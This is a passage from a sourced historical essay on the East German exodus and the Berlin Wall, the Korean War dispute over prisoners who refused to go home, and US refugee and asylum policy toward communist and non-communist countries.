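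Historians whom van Melis and Bispinck survey attribute the newcomers' successful integration to the Cold War and the labour shortage that came with the economic boom. The Cold War was just as intense in 1950, when the welcome was cool, so the need for workers probably accounts for much of the change.

### What the peaks show

The gap in living standards changed slowly, so it cannot explain why departures rose by four-fifths in 1953 and fell back almost as far in 1954. In July 1952 the SED announced that it would build socialism in the GDR. It pressed farmers into collectives, squeezed private businesses, harassed the churches and put heavy industry ahead of consumer goods. It then raised work quotas. On 17 June 1953, strikes that had started among Berlin building workers grew into a national uprising, which Soviet tanks put down. Before the uprising, the party had announced a "New Course"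 under Soviet pressure, which eased these policies and promised returning farmers their land.

The high figures of 1955 to 1957 look more like ordinary labour migration, since West German firms were hiring and no comparable upheaval had occurred in the East. Many young men were also leaving because they expected to be conscripted into the army the GDR had just announced, TIME reported in January 1956.

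Departures reached their lowest point in 1959 and rose by 38% in 1960, when the government forced most of the remaining private farmers into collectives. Farmers were only some of the additional emigrants, but the campaign coincided with food shortages that affected everyone. In the first quarter of 1961, 46,367 people arrived in the West, 40% more than a year earlier, according to TIME's *The Tramp of Migrants* (1961).

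Many people left that summer because they thought they would soon be unable to. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to sign a peace treaty with the GDR that would give it control of the routes out of West Berlin. The CIA's station in the city reported that East Germans feared losing their "last chance to escape". Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1961* records that daily registrations at Marienfelde rose from 1,100 on 3 August to 1,926 on 9 August and about 2,400 on 12 August. Under the rule for deciding to leave, people expected the cost *C* to jump, so some who might have gone in 1963 went at once. The surge is therefore a poor measure of how far opinion of the regime had worsened that summer.

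### Did Ulbricht force Khrushchev's hand?

Walter Ulbricht, who led the SED, had wanted the Berlin border closed for years. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Building of the Berlin Wall* (2001) dates the first East German requests to 1952. Soviet officials called the idea "politically unacceptable and grossly simplistic". In March 1953 they told the East Germans that closing the border would do too much damage to relations with the German people and the Western powers, and that the way to keep people was to treat them better.

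Harrison argues that Ulbricht eventually pushed a reluctant Khrushchev into agreeing to the Wall. The GDR depended on Soviet troops and money, but its weakness gave Ulbricht leverage, because Khrushchev believed that if communism failed there, the world would judge the Soviet system a failure too. The SED had made failure more damaging in July 1958 by declaring that East Germans would consume more per head than West Germans by 1961. That November Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a German peace treaty and turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city", but he let the deadline pass. He wanted to use West Berlin to make the West recognise the GDR, whereas Ulbricht wanted the city itself.

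Ulbricht began to act without asking the Soviets. In September 1960 East German guards checked the papers of the American ambassador to Bonn as he entered East Berlin, and a surprised Soviet diplomat called twice on the East German ambassador in Moscow to find out what was going on. In May 1961 the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin, Mikhail Pervukhin, warned that the East Germans wanted to stop free movement "as soon as possible by any means" and were showing "a somewhat unilateral approach". In early July Khrushchev secretly agreed to close the border.

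Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961), the record of their meeting in Moscow on 1 August, suggests that Khrushchev was a willing planner rather than a reluctant man whom Ulbricht had cornered. Khrushchev says he had asked Pervukhin to present Ulbricht with Khrushchev's own idea of an "iron ring around Berlin". He proposes that Soviet troops lay the ring and East Germans control it, chooses the public explanation, and insists on secrecy until the last moment. Ulbricht supplies practical details, such as walling up the doors of houses that opened onto West Berlin.

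Khrushchev had already decided by then, so the conversation cannot show how he reached his decision, but it is evidence against the idea that he was still stalling. Ulbricht also pressed just as hard for a separate peace treaty and never got it in those years, which is another difficulty for the thesis. He seems to have prevailed on the border because the exodus, caused partly by his own policies such as collectivisation, gave him a convincing argument. Harrison's account fits the years up to the spring of 1961 well, but in the final weeks both men wanted the border closed.

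The leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, met in Moscow from 3 to 5 August, and on 7 August the SED Politburo set the date for closing the border. In the early hours of Sunday 13 August, police and border troops tore up streets in central Berlin and strung barbed wire across them, with concrete barriers following within days.

### Workers or prestige?

The conversation of 1 August was mostly about the economy. Ulbricht said that shops had had no potatoes for two months and that he had started to ration butter. East Germans had two billion marks more to spend than the available goods were worth. The remedy was to freeze wages and raise some prices, but he could not do this "with an open border", presumably because people would respond by leaving. Khrushchev brought up the many engineers who had fled. Ulbricht complained of losing both refugees and the people who lived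 in East Berlin but worked in the West. Officially there were 75,000 such commuters, but he thought the real number was higher.

Khrushchev offered to replace the missing workers, saying that the Soviet Union had labour to spare and that its engineers "won't run away". If the GDR's only problem had been a labour shortage, this would have partly solved it. But Khrushchev himself wondered whether Soviet engineers would cause political trouble among Germans, and he and Ulbricht discussed whether to present the workers as "socialist help" or as a youth exchange. When Khrushchev raised the engineers again, Ulbricht fell silent, then said he wanted to think it through. The GDR claimed to be overtaking West Germany, so it could hardly import Soviet staff to replace people who had moved there.

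When Khrushchev and Ulbricht discussed how to close the border, Khrushchev was most concerned with appearances. Ulbricht planned to tell officials that the GDR had not yet won its competition with West Germany and had to protect its economy. Khrushchev objected that this would help Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, "since it means that you can't compete with West Germany". He wanted the GDR to give political reasons and the Warsaw Pact to publicly ask it to act. He also wanted no advance warning, because queues of traffic heading for Berlin would amount to a demonstration. He rejected a plan to seal off the whole city from the surrounding countryside, because refugees stranded in West Berlin would end up in a huge camp that West Berliners would show to tourists.

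The public explanation followed his advice. On 11 August the acting head of government, Willi Stoph, told the East German parliament that measures were needed against "human trafficking, headhunting and sabotage". The decree of 12 August cited the threat from West German militarists and described the new controls as those any sovereign state has. *Neues Deutschland*, the SED's newspaper, assured readers that their children were now safe from child-stealers. The Wall's official name later became the "anti-fascist protection rampart". The charge of headhunting had some basis, because West German employers did advertise for skilled workers in the East. But a barrier against spies and recruiters would not have needed to stop East Germans from leaving. Ernst Lemmer, the West German minister for all-German affairs, had said a week earlier that a regime unable to keep its people in their own country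 had failed.

In his private *Letter from Ulbricht to Khrushchev on Closing the Border Around West Berlin* (1961), written on 15 September, Ulbricht stated that a socialist country like the GDR could not compete peacefully with West Germany "with open borders" until the socialist countries produced more per head. He reported that the closure had strengthened the state's authority, that East Berlin shops now had good meat in the evenings, and that West Berlin was finished as a "show window" for capitalism. Ulbricht had a strong interest in presenting the closure to Khrushchev as a success. The same letter mentions that the police had cleared the streets of some young people who refused to work and put them in work camps.

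The leaders' decision is better evidence of their motives than their arguments are. Closing the border was a very public admission of failure, and Soviet officials had refused to do it in 1953 largely for that reason. By the end of August the CIA judged that the closure had "severely damaged" efforts to present the GDR as a sovereign and respectable state. A year later Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan agreed with Harold Wilson, who was visiting from Britain, that the Wall was a blot on communism, though he called it necessary. The leaders accepted the damage abroad because they thought the GDR would not survive the loss of its workforce. Of the 21,000 people who still reached the West in 1962, a quarter were 65 or older, which suggests that the government guarded its workers more closely than its pensioners.

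Prestige still mattered, but mainly because the exodus was already destroying it. The daily registrations at Marienfelde, the refugee center in West Berlin, made the news, and East Germans who stayed could see that their doctor or foreman had left. The Wall replaced this with a lasting embarrassment, but it kept workers in East Germany.

### Why Western governments were relieved

Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011) show that some American officials had hoped for months that fewer East Germans would come west. On 24 July Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, cabled that both Washington and Bonn thought it "to our long-range advantage that potential refugees remain" in East Germany. The Archive's editor, William Burr, takes him to mean that a steadier GDR would give Khrushchev less reason to threaten West Berlin, which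 American troops were committed to defend. Allen Lightner, the head of the American mission in West Berlin, noted that West Germany had been discouraging people from coming. He suggested threatening to reverse that policy to put pressure on Moscow.

Officials in Washington saw propaganda value in a border closure. A State Department memorandum of 18 July advised that if the communists cut off the flow of refugees, the United States should "advertise it to the world". But it also advised against making matters worse, because a revolt in East Germany might end in another bloody Soviet intervention or a wider war. On 30 July Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said on television that the East Germans had a right to close their border. His remark caused an uproar in West Germany.

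On 1 August Khrushchev told Ulbricht that Thompson had spoken to him about the problems the exodus was causing the West Germans, and he predicted that once the border was closed "all will be satisfied". Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, publicly condemned the closure as a "flagrant violation" of free movement in the city, but privately said that it was not a "shooting issue" and would make a Berlin settlement easier. The closure hurt morale in West Berlin, and within a week President Kennedy had sent Vice President Johnson and an army battle group to restore it.

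## Why did the Korean War drag on over prisoners who refused to go home?

In 1952, China kept fighting in Korea because it would not accept the embarrassment of some 14,000 captured soldiers refusing to go home, though it could easily spare their labour. The GDR, by contrast, accepted public embarrassment when it closed its border in 1961 to keep its workers.

By the summer of 1951 the Korean War was a stalemate. North Korea and China were fighting South Korea and the United Nations Command, a mainly American force. Armistice talks opened on 10 July 1951 and took two years and 575 meetings, during which the front barely moved. From early 1952 the main obstacle was disagreement over whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go.

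### Two readings of one treaty

Under Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, prisoners of war must be "released and repatriated without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". The Convention has no clause about prisoners who object. China and North Korea read the article as an absolute duty between states. According to the Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice*, the UN Command replied that the Convention's purpose was to protect prisoners. In December 1952 the UN General Assembly agreed, resolving that no state could use force to send a prisoner home.

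Some American officials privately thought their opponents had the better legal case. Frank Stelle, a State Department planner, wrote in a January 1952 memorandum that "the law is on the Communist side". The historian David Cheng Chang quotes the memorandum in *To Return Home or “Return to Taiwan”* (2011) and traces how Washington came to insist on voluntary repatriation anyway.

### Why Truman would not send everyone back

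The idea came from the US Army's psychological warfare branch in July 1951. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, acknowledged that UN propaganda had promised "safety and asylum" to soldiers who surrendered. They argued that letting such men stay would make future propaganda more effective. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, objected that this could delay the release of American prisoners. Within months, the Joint Chiefs mainly wanted their own men back, and Acheson was supporting President Truman, who had taken a personal interest in letting prisoners stay.

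Truman told officials in October 1951 that returning everyone would not be equitable. When the two sides exchanged lists that December, the UN Command had 132,000 prisoners and 37,000 civilian internees, while the communists listed only 11,559 prisoners. Truman also feared that men who had surrendered and helped the UN side would be "immediately done away with". At that stage he would still have returned everyone in exchange for a major concession. His negotiators proposed voluntary repatriation on 2 January 1952, and by the end of February he had made that position final.

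The forced returns of 1945 influenced the debate. Charles Bohlen, the State Department's Russia expert, reminded a meeting in March 1952 that the Soviet Union had persecuted its own prisoners when they came home from Germany. But he said there was "nothing altruistic about our position". He argued that if the United States gave way after taking so strong a stand, the communists would conclude that it would give way on anything. Admiral Turner Joy, the chief UN negotiator, later wrote that the major objective had been "to inflict upon the Communists a propaganda defeat". Truman's concern for the prisoners was probably sincere, since he expressed it in private before he had a public position to defend.

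### The screening of April 1952

Nobody in the UN Command knew how many prisoners would refuse to go home. In early April an American staff officer hinted to his Chinese counterpart that about 116,000 might return. That number was a guess by the UN chief of staff. He also expected more than half of the 20,000 Chinese prisoners to resist returning, but the American did not mention this. The communist side then agreed to a poll of the prisoners and supplied an amnesty statement to be broadcast over the camp loudspeakers.

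The UN Command wanted as many prisoners as possible to choose to return home. It warned them in announcements that if they refused, they might never see their families again and might spend many more months in the camp, with no promise about where they would be sent. Interviewers asked each man up to seven questions. As soon as he accepted return, they stopped and moved him to another compound. To avoid being sent back, he had to say that he would resist by force, for instance by fighting to the death or killing himself.

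On 19 April the Americans reported that 70,000 people would go back, only 5,100 of them Chinese. The Chinese staff officer was briefly unable to speak and asked for a recess. Chang assembled the results for the main Chinese compounds, some of them approximate:

| Compound | Prisoners in control | Number held | Chose return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Anti-communists | 7,000 | 400 | 6% |
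| 86 | Anti-communists | 8,600 | 1,128 | 13% |
| 70 | Neither side | 1,400 | 1,217 | 87% |
| 71 | Communists | 254 | 254 | 100% |
| Pusan hospital | Communists | 1,832 | 1,306 | 71% |

The compound where a prisoner was held predicted his choice far better than his past did. Many of the Chinese soldiers had fought for the Nationalists in the civil war before the communists captured them and put them into their own army. This history does little to explain why so many chose Taiwan, because two-thirds of the men who went there had served the Nationalists, as had 59% of a sample of 3,200 who wanted to return to China.

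### Violence in the camps

The camp authorities had let anti-communist prisoners run Compounds 72 and 86 since 1951, using them as guards and as teachers in a re-education programme that Washington had ordered. Philip Manhard, an American diplomat who questioned prisoners on Koje, the island with the main camps, reported that these trusties controlled food, clothing, fuel and access to medical treatment. They also tattooed anti-communist slogans on other prisoners, some by force, which gave the tattooed men a new reason to fear going home.

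On the night before the screening, the leaders of Compound 72 asked who wanted to return to China. Cai Pingsheng, whom Chang interviewed in 2007, stood up. Other prisoners beat him and sliced the tattooed skin off his forearm. In the morning an American officer found three bodies on a rubbish heap. One was Lin Xuebu, a former student of English. The post-mortem recorded two deep wounds and a missing patch of skin on his arm, 12 centimetres by 7. Two Chinese-American interpreters told Joy that most of the men they saw were too terrified to give their real choice and answered "Taiwan" to every question.

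Communist prisoners killed people too. HistoryNet reports about fifteen murders of Korean prisoners in 1951. In Compound 78, communists executed three supposed collaborators, and guards had to rescue 200 other men. North Korea sent an estimated 280 agents to Koje to organise resistance, and in 1952 North Korean prisoners kidnapped the camp's commandant, General Francis Dodd. After the screening, leaders in the separate camps for pro-communist Chinese approved the killing of seventeen "traitors". Guards also killed prisoners. They had orders to shoot to kill any prisoner who attacked them, and on 1 October 1952 they killed 56 pro-communist Chinese on the island of Cheju.

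The screening was therefore far from a free vote. In Compound 72, asking to go home was the risky choice, so the 400 requests to return are better evidence of what the men wanted than the 6,600 refusals. The unanimous result in communist-run Compound 71 is no more informative than those refusals. Even the result in Compound 70 is doubtful evidence, because its men chose to return after the influential head of their prisoner guards announced that he was going home.

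People who knew the camps thought many more Chinese prisoners would have gone home if they had been free to choose. An American embassy officer guessed that at most a quarter of the Chinese would pick Taiwan. The two interpreters thought 85% of the men in the anti-communist compounds would go home if the Americans removed the leaders and gave the men time and instruction. American, Chinese communist and Nationalist intelligence each put the number of committed anti-communists at about 3,000, or one in seven. However, a surprise re-screening soon afterwards changed only 415 decisions, though Chang considers it half-hearted. He also accepts that 3,000 real refusals would have left Truman with much the same problem as 14,000, because the Americans would still have had to use force on men who expected to die if they went back.

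### Who went where

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors told China to stop demanding the return of every prisoner. On 30 March the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed handing those unwilling to go home to a neutral state, and the two sides signed an agreement on prisoners on 8 June. Ten days later South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, ordered his guards to start freeing North Korean prisoners who did not want to go back, and about 27,000 got out. The armistice followed on 27 July.

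The UN Command then moved its remaining 22,604 prisoners who refused to go home, 14,704 of them Chinese, to a neutral commission with Indian guards. Officials from their home countries had ninety days to persuade them to return. Anti-communist leaders obstructed the sessions, which took place on only ten days and reached about 3,500 men. Fewer than 150 of these men requested repatriation. Several hundred more prisoners did so after escaping from their compounds, which brought the total to 628.

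By June 1954, 14,342 of the Chinese prisoners were in Taiwan and 7,110 had returned to China. About 34,600 Korean prisoners, including those Rhee freed, had avoided returning to the North, while about 75,800 had gone back.

The communist side handed the commission 359 men who refused to go home: 23 Americans, one Briton and 335 South Koreans. In the end, 21 Americans, the Briton and 325 South Koreans stayed with the communists. More than 3,700 Americans went home, so fewer than one in a hundred American prisoners refused. The South Korean figure is harder to interpret, because North Korea had put many captured South Koreans into its own army and left them off its prisoner lists.

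### How the governments used the numbers

Taiwan's Nationalist government welcomed the men as "Anti-Communist Heroes" and made 23 January, the date of their release as civilians, an annual Freedom Day. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, said people on the mainland would make the same choice if they could. His foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that 80% of the Chinese prisoners had chosen freedom. That figure matches the early screening returns, but the final share was two-thirds. The Nationalists repeatedly cited the episode to justify holding China's UN seat.

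Beijing denied that the prisoners had chosen not to return. Zhou Enlai accused the United States of detaining them by force and, at the 1954 Geneva conference, demanded their return. Even his allies gave him little support, and the Chinese press soon stopped mentioning the prisoners.

Washington was also quiet. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council that the release was one of the greatest psychological victories over communism so far, but President Eisenhower made no public statement. Six months earlier, he had omitted from his armistice address two sentences about the enemy prisoners' right to choose. In *The Hijacked War* (2020), Chang suspects that advisers did not want voters to think that American soldiers had died for Chinese ones.

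### The cost of the delay, and who caused it

Chang counts fifteen months of delay, from Truman's final decision in late February 1952 to the agreement of June 1953. Ball, an American officer, finds in the 1968 thesis *Prisoner of War Negotiations* that repatriation was the only unresolved issue for the last fourteen months of the talks.

About 12,300 Americans died in the last two years of the war. Chang compares this with the 14,000 men who went to Taiwan, or nearly one American death per man. But the talks had already run for more than seven months before Truman made up his mind. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 7,500 fell within the fifteen months, or one for every two men. On the same assumption, Chang's minimum figures for the two years imply that about 55,000 Chinese soldiers and 86,000 North Korean civilians died in those fifteen months. These two numbers are much less reliable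 because he got his minimums by halving estimates for the whole war.

Whether the war would have ended sooner without the prisoner dispute depends largely on Stalin. Chang thinks peace would probably have come by mid-1952. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian who worked on Soviet documents, argues that Stalin wanted the war to continue because it tied the Americans down. If so, he might have found another obstacle to peace. He had backed China's refusal to compromise when North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, wanted to settle, and the deadlock broke within a month of Stalin's death. But Zhou protested in Moscow when Stalin's successors told him to give way, so the Chinese leaders had their own reasons for holding out. Stalin probably could have prolonged the war without the prisoners, but they gave him an issue on which neither Truman nor China's leader, Mao Zedong, wanted to yield.

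### What were the prisoners worth?

In 1953 the UN Command offered cash to communist pilots, who could bring a jet with them, but the prisoners had nothing comparable to offer. The Americans had tried to persuade them to go home and never offered them a place in the United States. American military intelligence did secretly recruit several hundred Chinese prisoners as agents and send them into North Korea, where more than half died or were captured. Washington valued the rest for the principle, for propaganda, and because it hoped enemy soldiers would surrender more readily in future wars.

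China's conduct is the clearest evidence that prestige mattered. North Korea was small and had lost a far larger share of its people, yet by March 1952 it had stopped insisting on the return of all its men. China had more than half a billion people and held out for another year. If the communist governments had mainly wanted labour or soldiers, North Korea should have been the more stubborn of the two. China also made little use of the prisoners it recovered. Chang reports that officials investigated them for a year, expelled 91.8% of the 2,900 Communist Party members among them from the party, and let nobody rejoin the army. China may also have had a military motive, since more of its soldiers might have surrendered if they could expect to end up in Taiwan.

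In August 1951 Taiwan's defence ministry judged it necessary to accept the prisoners for both "political and human resources" reasons, and after they arrived Taiwan kept nearly all of them in the armed forces. But 14,000 men added little to an army of several hundred thousand. They mattered more politically, because the government had lost the mainland and still claimed to speak for all of China. In his diary in January 1954, Chiang called their arrival "a significant psychological victory in the struggle against the Russians".

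## Whom did the West admit as refugees from communism, and whom did it turn away?

In March 1952 President Truman approved a programme to help people who had fled communist Europe, weeks after he finally decided that enemy prisoners in Korea could refuse to go home. His officials thought every escape discredited the Soviet system, but feared that refugees stuck in bad camps would discredit the West. Over the next three decades the United States admitted more than a million people from communist countries. People fleeing governments that Washington supported found it much harder to get in.

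### What the planners wanted from escapees

The National Security Council set American policy on defectors in a 1951 paper, NSC 86/1. The Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated American psychological warfare, gave the paper's main points in its 1953 plan, *A National Psychological Program with Respect to Escapees from the Soviet Orbit*. The chief aim was to put "the maximum strain on the Soviet structure of power" by threatening the regime's control of its own people. The Council also hoped to gain intelligence and propaganda, deprive communist governments of valuable staff, spread confusion among them, and acquire people with useful knowledge, but it did not mention a need for ordinary workers.

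The Council wanted as many Soviet citizens as possible to defect, but from the satellite states it wanted only key people for the time being. An appendix to its paper suggests that the expense of resettlement was one reason. Food for a refugee in a camp cost about 50 cents a day and passage from Bremerhaven to New York on a military ship cost $137.46, but settling a family on a farm overseas could cost $3,500 to $6,000 or more. Few countries were willing to take refugees, either. Australia was short of houses, Latin American cities seemed to have enough workers, and American public opinion had favoured restrictive immigration for years. Few Soviet citizens could get past their own border guards, so the United States could invite them all to defect without much risk that many would come.

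The Board thought an escape had an effect even if nobody publicised it. The neighbours knew that someone had chosen to leave, the authorities blamed local officials, and the police had to watch everyone more closely. The regime therefore faced "a continuing refutation of its claims to popular support". The Board had no measurements to support this. It inferred from bitter Soviet attacks on the American effort that Soviet leaders feared it, though they could also have been angry about losing secrets and skilled people.

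The Council warned that turning back or mishandling any defector from a communist country would harm the whole effort. According to the Board, many Soviet citizens believed that if they fled, the West would hand them back, as American and British soldiers had done with others in 1945.

### The Escapee Program

The Psychological Strategy Board's *Psychological Operations Plan for Soviet Orbit Escapees Phase A* (1951) conceded that the camps were mostly inadequate and that morale in them was low. The Board argued that the West had to prove it was "a desirable place to which to flee" before its efforts to attract defectors could succeed. It also wanted every genuine escapee treated well because potential agents and intelligence sources would hear about it.

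The Board planned for 18,000 people in 1952, of whom 12,000 had escaped since 1945 and still had nowhere to settle, and 6,000 were expected to arrive that year. The plan left out East Germans, who were leaving in far larger numbers. Its budget was $7.2 million, or $400 per person, made up of $3.5 million for transport, $2.7 million for care in Europe and $1 million for administration. Truman (1952) told Congress that $4.3 million would come from foreign aid funds and the rest from other sources, including private donors. He justified the spending as contributing to the defence of the North Atlantic area. The historian Susan Carruthers argues in *Between Camps* (2005) that his administration had invented a new legal status, the "escapee", which helped harden the border between the blocs.

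Congress had authorised up to $100 million for escapees in 1951, mainly to form them into military units attached to NATO forces. Hopkins (1952), in *Program for Exploitation and Utilization of Escapees*, outlined three years of recruitment and training for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Board expected such units to affect morale in communist armies and was not much concerned with their size, writing that "the concept rather than the order of magnitude is of the essence".

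The US Army enlisted few escapees. A 1950 law, amended in 1951, let it enlist up to 12,500 foreigners. By the end of 1951, about 4,000 escapees had applied, 1,500 of them were going through security screening, and the Army had enlisted 113.

Each year about 400 escapees were too old or ill to resettle, or failed security checks. They had little to offer as workers or agents, yet the Board proposed to pay European governments to take them in. It wanted special arrangements even for criminals and security risks, to avoid "undesirable psychological repercussions". American officials were therefore willing to protect the West's reputation by paying for the upkeep of people they could not use, though these people were few and the officials wanted them to live in Europe.

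The Escapee Program grew under President Eisenhower, as Mazurkiewicz recounts in *Repatriation or Redefection?* (2022). Its parent agency published an illustrated booklet about it, *Escape to freedom* (1954). A covering memorandum, Dawson's *Escapee Program Report* (1953), shows that a government working group was reviewing how well this relief programme met the objectives of NSC 86/1, a policy on defectors. Many other refugees were still in camps years after the war because, as Mazurkiewicz notes, receiving countries had rejected them for their age, health or lack of skills.

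### Who got into the United States

The United States had no comprehensive refugee law until 1980. The Displaced Persons Act of 1948 eventually provided 400,000 visas for people the war had uprooted in Europe, but at first it deducted them from the future immigration quotas of the recipients' home countries. The Refugee Relief Act of 1953 allowed up to 205,000 visas. Brill (1983), in *The Endless Debate*, describes it as requiring refugees to come from communist or communist-dominated countries, but notes that it also covered people displaced by military operations or natural disasters.

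When these laws expired, presidents used *parole*, which allowed the attorney general to let people in temporarily, without visas, in an emergency or in the public interest. Congress had not meant it for refugees. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the government paroled in 32,000 Hungarians, and some Hungarian Olympic athletes settled in the United States. Cubans came after Fidel Castro's revolution of 1959, and by mid-1974 roughly 600,000 were living in the United States. Between 1975 and 1979 the government paroled in 290,075 people from Indochina, where communists had won the wars in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The United States had fought on the losing side and felt an obligation to these refugees, so propaganda was not its only motive.

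By 1979 about a million people had entered the United States on parole. The first sizeable group from a non-communist country was the Asians whom Uganda expelled in 1972. In 1965 Congress had also reserved 6% of ordinary visas for refugees, but only for people fleeing communist countries, the Middle East or a natural disaster that the president had recognised, and no president ever recognised a disaster for this purpose.

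The Refugee Act of 1980 replaced these rules with the United Nations definition of a refugee, which is based on a well-founded fear of persecution. President Carter said the act would allow fair treatment of refugees "regardless of their country of origin". However, of the 154,000 refugees the United States admitted in the 1981 fiscal year, 125,000 came from Asia, 14,300 from the Soviet Union, 6,500 from Eastern Europe, 2,200 from Africa, and 2,000 from Latin America and the Caribbean. If nearly all the Asian refugees came from Indochina, about 95% of that year's refugees had left communist countries.

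### The sailor the Coast Guard sent back

On 23 November 1970 Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor, jumped from a Soviet fishing vessel onto the *Vigilant*, an American Coast Guard cutter moored beside it off Massachusetts. He asked for asylum. The captain telephoned Boston for instructions, and Admiral William Ellis ordered him to return Kudirka, later explaining that he had not wanted to upset fishing arrangements with the Soviets. The Americans let five men from the Soviet vessel come aboard and beat Kudirka. An American officer then piloted the boat that carried him back.

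The public was outraged, as Hanson recounts in *Behind the Paper Curtain* (1978). The Nixon administration called the affair an aberration and reaffirmed the country's commitment to asylum. In 1974 the State Department ruled that Kudirka was an American citizen because his mother had been born in the United States. The Soviet authorities released him, and he moved there that November.

Hanson agrees that the case was an aberration, but only because Kudirka came from a communist country. The head of the State Department's refugee office told Hanson that the United States had historically not sent people back to any communist country except Yugoslavia. That leaves out the Soviet citizens whom American soldiers forced onto trains after the war, but it fits the policy that followed.

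### The same country under two governments

The treatment of refugees from Chile, Vietnam and Iran changed when their governments did.

| Country | Under a government Washington opposed | Under a government Washington supported |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | After 1970: visas quickly extended for 400 to 600 asylum seekers | After 1973: 26 admitted out of about 150 who applied through the UN |
| Vietnam | 1975: 130,000 South Vietnamese admitted | 1974–75: eight South Vietnamese applied; State Department advised refusing all |
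| Iran | 1984 cases: 66% of asylum claims approved | 1971–75: about 30 applied; few if any approved |

In September 1973 the Chilean army overthrew Salvador Allende, an elected Marxist president whose government the United States had tried to destabilise. Thousands of Chileans fled, as did many of the 13,000 foreigners who had found refuge in Chile under Allende. The UN refugee agency asked governments for help, and West Germany, France and Sweden each took between 800 and 1,100 people. Sweden had only about eight million inhabitants, yet it accepted at least thirty times as many of these refugees as the United States did. The three European governments gained no propaganda against Moscow by taking in left-wing opponents of a right-wing dictatorship.

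Many of the people in most danger did not apply because American law barred communists from entering. The attorney general could have used parole to admit them, but members of Congress objected that Marxists would endanger national security. The State Department argued that a programme would improve America's image by showing that its concern for refugees did not depend on the kind of government they were fleeing. In June 1975 the attorney general agreed to consider up to 400 cases, but by mid-January 1976 only 27 people had arrived.

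The Iranian applicants were mostly students in the United States who had protested against the Shah, an American ally whose secret police were feared. A government official told Hanson that granting them asylum would officially confirm that Iran persecuted its own people, and that the Shah's government would consider this "a slap in the face". American officials understood that an asylum decision was a public judgement on the applicant's government. They refused the students asylum but usually let them stay under a temporary status that officials could withdraw.

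These comparisons are limited because the figures measure different things and the dangers changed along with the governments. Many of the South Vietnamese who came in 1975 had worked for the Americans or the defeated government, and Iran's 1979 revolution changed who was at risk. The Chilean case is harder to explain by danger, since the military government was imprisoning, torturing and executing people, and Allende's had done nothing comparable.

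### Cubans and Haitians

Cubans and Haitians came to Florida from neighbouring countries that were both poor and ruled by dictators, but only Cuba's government was communist. When Hanson asked James Greene, the immigration service's deputy commissioner, whether Cubans would face persecution if they went back, Greene replied that "if they have fled from a communist government they are refugees". Haitians had to prove that they would face persecution. Between January 1974 and May 1975, the State Department gave its opinion on 578 Haitian asylum requests and recommended approving 19, or about 3%.

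Officials said that most Haitians had come for work, and noted that some had first lived safely in the Bahamas. Yet thousands of Cubans had entered the United States after living safely in Spain. A State Department official dealing with Eastern Europe admitted that most of the region's thousands of applicants were "technically not eligible for asylum, but get it anyway". Many Haitians probably did want better jobs, but officials disqualified them for a motive they ignored in applicants from communist countries.

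The courts and the Carter administration made some concessions to the Haitians, including a right to a hearing before an immigration judge. Between April and September 1980, about 125,000 Cubans sailed from the port of Mariel to Florida. Carter first welcomed them and then tried to stop the boats. In the same year the immigration service caught about 15,000 Haitians without visas. The government let the Cubans stay but did not classify them as refugees, and for the first time it considered Cubans and Haitians together as migrants from the Caribbean. When it could control how many Cubans came, it had been willing to presume that every one of them was a refugee. In 1981 President Reagan ordered the Coast Guard to intercept migrant boats outside American waters.

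### The asylum cases of 1984

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated whether officials were applying the 1980 law evenly. GAO's *Asylum* (1987) covers applications on which the State Department gave its opinion in 1984. The auditors sampled 2,027 applications, could not obtain 577 of the files, and used the other 1,450 to make estimates for all 32,426. They left out Cubans and Haitians because of the "unique characteristics" of their claims. The last column below comes from *Study Cites Asylum Discrepancies*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times report on the results.

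| Country | Applications | All decided cases approved | Visitor-visa holders approved | Approved after claiming torture, arrest or imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 11,004 | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Nicaragua | 6,355 | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| Poland | 1,256 | 49% | 44% | 80% |
| Iran | 6,552 | 66% | 64% | 64% |

The GAO cautioned that the gaps did not necessarily show bias. About 73% of the files contained no reason for the decision, and the auditors could not compare how well applicants had documented their claims or how badly they had suffered. The missing files made the auditors less certain that the sample was representative, but they found no sign that these absences had distorted the results.

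The law partly explains El Salvador's low approval rate. The country was in a civil war, and about 60% of its applicants said they feared the fighting in general. The law required a fear of being singled out, so officials rejected every claim based only on general fear of fighting, whatever the applicant's country. 85% of the Salvadorans had also entered illegally, and illegal entrants of every nationality did badly.

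Neither the grounds applicants claimed nor the way they entered the country explains the gap in approval rates between Poles and Nicaraguans. Almost 90% of applicants from both countries claimed political persecution, and officials approved 51% of these claims from Poles but only 7% of those from Nicaraguans. Most applicants in both groups had entered legally on visitor visas. The Poles may have had better evidence, but nobody could check this because officials did not record the reasons for their decisions.

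Foreign policy could easily have influenced the results. The State Department gave an opinion on each case, and the final decision matched it 96% of the time. The immigration service had initially disagreed with the department in 2,496 cases, and it changed its position in 92% of them. Senator Arlen Specter, who had requested the study, concluded that the State Department controlled the process. A spokesman for the immigration service replied that asylum was not a quota system and that there was no evidence the country was sending people back to persecution. The service had deported only 312 of the 21,032 people it turned down, though 212 of the 312 were Salvadorans. It had not started deportation proceedings against most of the others, so they remained in the country without legal status.

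### Nicaragua, Iran and the limits of anti-communism

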